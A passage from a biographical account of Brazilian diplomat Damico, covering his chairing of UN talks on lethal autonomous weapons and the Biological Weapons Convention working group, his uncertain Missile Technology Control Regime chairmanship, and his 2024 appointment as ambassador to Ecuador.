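The report's main conclusion is that states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL. Article 36 called this circular, which seems right, because IHL already forbids any attack that breaks it. A weapon that can only be used unlawfully was therefore prohibited before the Group met. The conclusion would help a military lawyer only if it identified which weapons cannot be used lawfully.

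The ICRC agreed that the sentence "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". It also pointed out that the wording covers use but not development, and arguably misses weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances. But it saw more value in the report as a whole. It thought the Group had set out a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations that "could form the basis for new international rules" if states filled in the details. It noted that some of these details were in states' own proposals and had featured in Damico's draft.

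The two organisations therefore read the text in much the same way but disagreed about its value. The ICRC described a structure that prohibits some weapons and limits the rest, which is the two-tier approach in outline, though not in name. Article 36 suspected that Russia, the United States, China and India had conceded just enough to stop other states from leaving for another forum. This is a guess about motives, and the same text would have resulted if those governments had simply refused anything beyond existing law.

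### The Group after Damico

Acheson predicted in May that the November meeting would give the Group ten days, because Russia would not allow more, and a mandate much like the old one. Acheson was right about the ten days, but the mandate went further than predicted. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the parties took note of Damico's report and told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Group would meet for ten days every year and report to the Seventh Review Conference, preferably finishing before the end of 2025. It was the first time the Group had been told to draft the contents of an instrument, though not to make that instrument binding. Reaching Critical Will reported that delegations negotiated this mandate in private too.

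The parties decided that the next chair should come from the Eastern European Group, one of the UN's regional groups, but the post went to Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, which belongs to the Western group.

By 18 December 2025, the Group had a provisional draft, published as its *Rolling text* (2025), on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This is close to Damico's paragraph 19. Both describe what the machine does, and neither mentions artificial intelligence. The later version drops "track" and "once activated", and replaces "apply force to" with "engage". It also settles two questions he had left open: a system still counts if a person sets the parameters of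 the target, or if its use kills nobody.

The rolling text also has counterparts to other parts of his draft. It would prohibit the use of LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", where he had written "anticipated and controlled". It includes limits on targets, duration and area, still worded with "should". It omits the words "predictable" and "explainable". In March 2026 the ICRC was still calling for a ban on systems that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain (ICRC, 2026).

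None of this shows that the later drafters worked from Damico's text. His draft drew on states' proposals, and a functional description of the weapons already had wide support in 2023. The same delegations could easily have arrived at similar wording again.

The Group adopted its final report under this mandate in September 2026. Løvold (2026) called it "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute that would have been familiar to Damico. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that a disagreement over observers' rights disrupted the first day.

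At first, a clear majority there supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the wording through the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the text contained neither phrase, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

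## Chairing talks on biological weapons and missiles, and the move to Ecuador

Damico took on a second chairmanship while the autonomous weapons talks were still under way. On 15 March 2023, five days after his closing remarks to the Group, he became chair of a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons.

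The treaty has no system for checking whether its members comply, and no permanent organisation like the one that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Its support unit in Geneva has four staff. In the 1990s member states began negotiating a protocol to add verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States announced that it could not support any result. The working draft still had more than 1,200 pairs of square brackets around wording that states had not agreed, though many diplomats now remember the protocol as nearly finished. For the next two decades some governments resisted even discussing verification.

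The treaty's Ninth Review Conference, in late 2022, created the Working Group and put compliance and verification back on the agenda. The group's mandate covers seven topics and allows for "possible legally-binding measures". The conference also asked the group to recommend how to set up two new mechanisms, one to help members cooperate on the peaceful use of biology and one to review scientific developments. The group had 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 but was encouraged to finish by the end of 2025. It had to adopt its final report by consensus.

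The most detailed account of its first year is *The BWC Working Group* (2023), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie for the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Lentzos's yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, covers the same sessions but relies on Guthrie for much of what happened at them, so the two accounts are only partly independent.

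### Elected, then stepping aside

Members of the convention nominate office holders through three groups: western, eastern and non-aligned. The review conference had not decided which group would get the chair. After informal discussions, the non-aligned group nominated Damico as chair, and the western and eastern groups nominated Camille Petit of France and Irakli Jgenti of Georgia as vice-chairs.

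Members elected Damico by acclamation. He then told them that he would still be chairing the autonomous weapons talks until May. Petit presided over the rest of the two-day session so that Damico would not be running two processes at once. Damico and Petit had circulated a draft agenda just before the session opened. Russia offered an alternative modelled on one from 1995, and delegations worked from both. By the evening of 16 March they had adopted an agenda and a timetable running into 2026, which appear in the *Procedural report of the first session of the Working Group* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Guthrie was surprised that they had planned so far ahead, and warned that delegations wanting to slow the talks could later insist on keeping to the plan.

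Damico chaired the next two sessions, which divided the topics as follows.

| Session | Topic | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 7–18 August 2023 | International cooperation and assistance, including the proposed mechanism | 4 |
| | Science and technology, including the proposed review mechanism | 4 |
| | National laws and controls | 2 |
| 4–8 December 2023 | Confidence-building and transparency | 1 |
| | Compliance and verification | 3 |
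| | Organisation, institutions and finance | 1 |

The seventh topic, help for a country exposed to danger by a violation of the treaty, had to wait until 2024.

### August: the order of speakers

Russia raised three points of order on the first day in August. It first complained that statements by non-governmental organisations had "politicized" the review conference. Damico answered that he would step in if any statement was out of order. Russia then objected to opening with presentations from international bodies. Damico went ahead with them on the understanding that this set no precedent, and nobody objected.

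The third dispute took up most of the afternoon. When Damico gave the floor to the European Union, Russia protested that an observer was speaking ahead of the treaty's members. He suspended the meeting for 15 minutes, but it resumed nearly two hours later, without a solution. Damico then asked whether any member state wished to speak. None did, so he asked whether any observer did, and the EU read its statement. This order met Russia's stated objection. In May, on the last night of the autonomous weapons talks, he had instead given way to Russia and sent the observers out.

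### Facilitators and informal papers

Damico and his vice-chairs appointed about 20 diplomats as facilitators, also called friends of the chair. They worked in small teams, each of which took one topic, consulted delegations between meetings and reported back. The facilitators made the first attempts to find common ground in these talks, whereas Damico had written the substantive draft himself in the talks on autonomous weapons.

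On cooperation, the facilitators from the Philippines and Canada outlined a committee open to all members, a steering group of 15 that would decide by consensus, and a fund to which any member could apply for project money. Delegations liked parts of this, but none endorsed all of it. They disagreed over how to choose the 15 and whether to pay for the work from compulsory contributions, which are predictable, or voluntary ones, which are easier to agree on but may never arrive.

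For the science review, some states wanted a small panel of experts and others wanted a body open to all. Most of those who stated a preference favoured a mix of the two. Delegations cited artificial intelligence more often than any other technology from outside biology that could change the risks. They noted that it might help researchers find cheaper drugs, but might also help someone make a pathogen more infectious.

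The facilitators on both mechanisms put their ideas into "food for thought" papers. Delegations took longer to agree on the status of those papers than on anything else in the session's report. Some held that the papers should have no standing outside the conference room, while others asked why, in that case, they had been written. As a compromise, the report listed both papers and stated that they did not commit any delegation.

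Damico also issued two compilations of states' proposals, one for each mechanism. According to Lentzos, he did not judge where consensus might lie. This was much more cautious than his approach to autonomous weapons, but he had more time. The Working Group had to produce only one substantive report, at the end of its work, whereas the autonomous weapons talks had to produce one every year. His cautious approach also left the hardest choices for later. Guthrie thought it difficult to imagine members adopting one mechanism without the other, because governments had linked the two politically for years.

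Damico tried to save time on the routine report, too. He circulated parts of a draft on the third day and asked for comments while the discussions continued. The report that members adopted on 18 August was purely procedural.

### December: verification returns

At the December session, states discussed verification under the treaty for the first time in two decades. The facilitators were Alonso Martínez of Mexico and Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who later succeeded Damico as chair of the autonomous weapons talks. They suggested that any new arrangement should be politically palatable, technologically feasible and affordable over the long term.

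Delegations broadly agreed that no single technique would be enough to verify compliance. Living organisms occur in nature and many have peaceful uses, so members could not simply copy the methods used for chemical or nuclear weapons. But they had no common definition of verification, and disagreed on whether it was meant to let a state demonstrate its own compliance, reassure it about others, or deter cheating. The United States argued that periodic inspections of biological facilities would not provide the information needed to verify compliance. China called a verification mechanism urgent, and Iran pressed for a legally binding agreement. Some states wanted to return to the 2001 drafts, and others wanted to start again.

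Damico said he intended to be ready to formulate recommendations on compliance and verification before his term ended in 2024. That was ambitious because delegations had not yet agreed on a starting point. He did not issue a compilation of proposals this time.

On the final day Russia challenged the status of working papers from the EU, but no other delegation supported the challenge. Interpretation ended at 18:00 and the meeting moved to a smaller room. Members adopted the report at 20:19, after a formal decision allowed the EU to submit its views in writing.

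Three days later Damico reported to the treaty's annual meeting, where a similar dispute over observers had already blocked the programme and the rules of procedure. The chair used the gap to let him speak, after Russia had made sure that no discussion would follow. Damico counted 34 meetings, 46 working papers, 13 expert panels and more than 430 delegates from around 120 states, but the Working Group had reached no substantive conclusions. He told delegates to be "prepared to roll up your sleeves for a very intense 2024" and promised to try to reach "a safe harbour" by the end of that year.

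### Meyer takes over

Damico chaired no sessions in 2024, having left Geneva before the Working Group next met on 19 August. Members elected another Brazilian, Frederico Meyer, by acclamation to serve the rest of Damico's term, as Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *Discussions on assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024).

Meyer was soon working on the two mechanisms that had occupied most of the August 2023 session. At a retreat in Montreux in November, he described a proposal to set both up with provisional mandates and use them to inform the work on verification, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Fourth Session and preparations for the Fifth* (2024). Consultations stopped abruptly on 12 December. The next day Meyer gave a speech that CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) describes as the most furious Guthrie had seen in international diplomacy.

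No one can know whether Damico would have done better. He had gathered the proposals but never had to ask states to choose between them. UNODA still lists Meyer as chair for the tenth session, due to open on 7 December 2026. In the March 2023 timetable, members set aside the last week of meetings in 2026 for the final report if they had not finished it by the end of 2025.

### The missile regime

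Damico's third chairmanship, of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), is much harder to document. The MTCR is an informal group of 35 states that coordinate their export controls on missiles, drones and related technology. The G7 countries founded it in 1987 to keep missiles that could carry nuclear weapons from spreading, and its members, known as partners, later extended that aim to chemical and biological weapons.

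The partners agree on guidelines and a control list by consensus, then apply them through their own national laws. The strictest category covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which partners have promised to export only on rare occasions. For less sensitive items, including many parts and materials with civilian uses, each government decides case by case. The commitments are political, so a partner that breaks them does not violate a treaty.

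Brazil joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995 and first held the chair in 2009. It became chair again, succeeding Switzerland, at the plenary in Rio de Janeiro, which ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023. The Brazilian government promised to balance control of sensitive technology against the right to develop it for legitimate purposes, including space programmes. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, link this promise to complaints from developing countries that such regimes deny them advanced technology. They also report that the partners failed to agree on a public statement for the second year running.

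Brazil's original choice was Antonio José Vallim Guerreiro, a former ambassador to Russia. On 31 March 2023, Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the partners had unanimously approved him as chair for 2023–2024. In July 2026 the regime's website listed Damico as current chair and Benno Laggner of Switzerland as former chair, but did not mention Guerreiro, so he may never have taken up the post. It is unclear when or why the change was made. Brockmann and Héau name only Brazil as chair in Rio, so it is also unclear whether Damico presided there.

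The website's biography of Damico still placed him in Geneva almost two years after he had left. It describes his work on autonomous weapons as finished, so it probably dates from between late 2023 and August 2024.

Brazil may well still have held the chair. MTCR's *Our Mission*, the regime's home page, listed Brazil as chair in July 2026, and Brockmann and Héau found no sign that the partners had agreed on a successor for 2024–25. Damico could also have kept the role after leaving Geneva, since Laggner's main job was in Vienna and the regime's point of contact is in Paris, but a page that nobody had corrected is poor evidence that he did.

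In 2023, the Swiss chair visited countries outside the regime and briefed other organisations as part of the role. The website lists Damico's title but no similar activities.

### Ambassador to Ecuador

The Senate received President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's nomination of Damico as ambassador to Ecuador on 3 July 2024. The next day the committee added a strategic plan for the posting to the file, as its rules require. Rodrigues submitted his report on 12 August, and Nelsinho Trad stood in for him as rapporteur at the hearing two days later. According to Senado Federal, the committee approved Damico by 13 votes to 1, and the full Senate approved him the same day by 47 to 1, with one abstention. The government published the appointment in the official gazette on 21 August, two days after Meyer's election in Geneva.

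The move to Ecuador put Damico back in charge of an embassy but did not raise his grade, which was already the highest. Guthrie nevertheless wrote in CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024) that Brazil had "promoted" him before his rotation was complete.

His predecessor in Quito was Pompeu Andreucci Neto, who served there from 2022 to 2024 and then became consul general in Atlanta, according to a CV published by Global Atlanta.

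The posting took Damico back to trade and regional politics, in a country with a serious security crisis. In January 2024 President Daniel Noboa had declared a state of exception and recognised an internal armed conflict, sending the armed forces against criminal groups as drug trafficking spread. Rodrigues listed military and police work among the areas in which Brazil and Ecuador cooperate. Trade between the two countries came to 1.26 billion dollars in 2023, and Brazil sold Ecuador about ten times as much as it bought. Brazil's exports included vehicles, medicines, wheat and sugar, while Ecuador's included lead, preserved fish and cocoa paste.

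The latest official record of Damico's post is the gazette notice of 21 August 2024, so it is unconfirmed whether he is still in Quito in December 2026. He may well be, as he would have been there for a little over two years, less than he spent in either Singapore or Asunción and well within the five-year limit for heads of mission.
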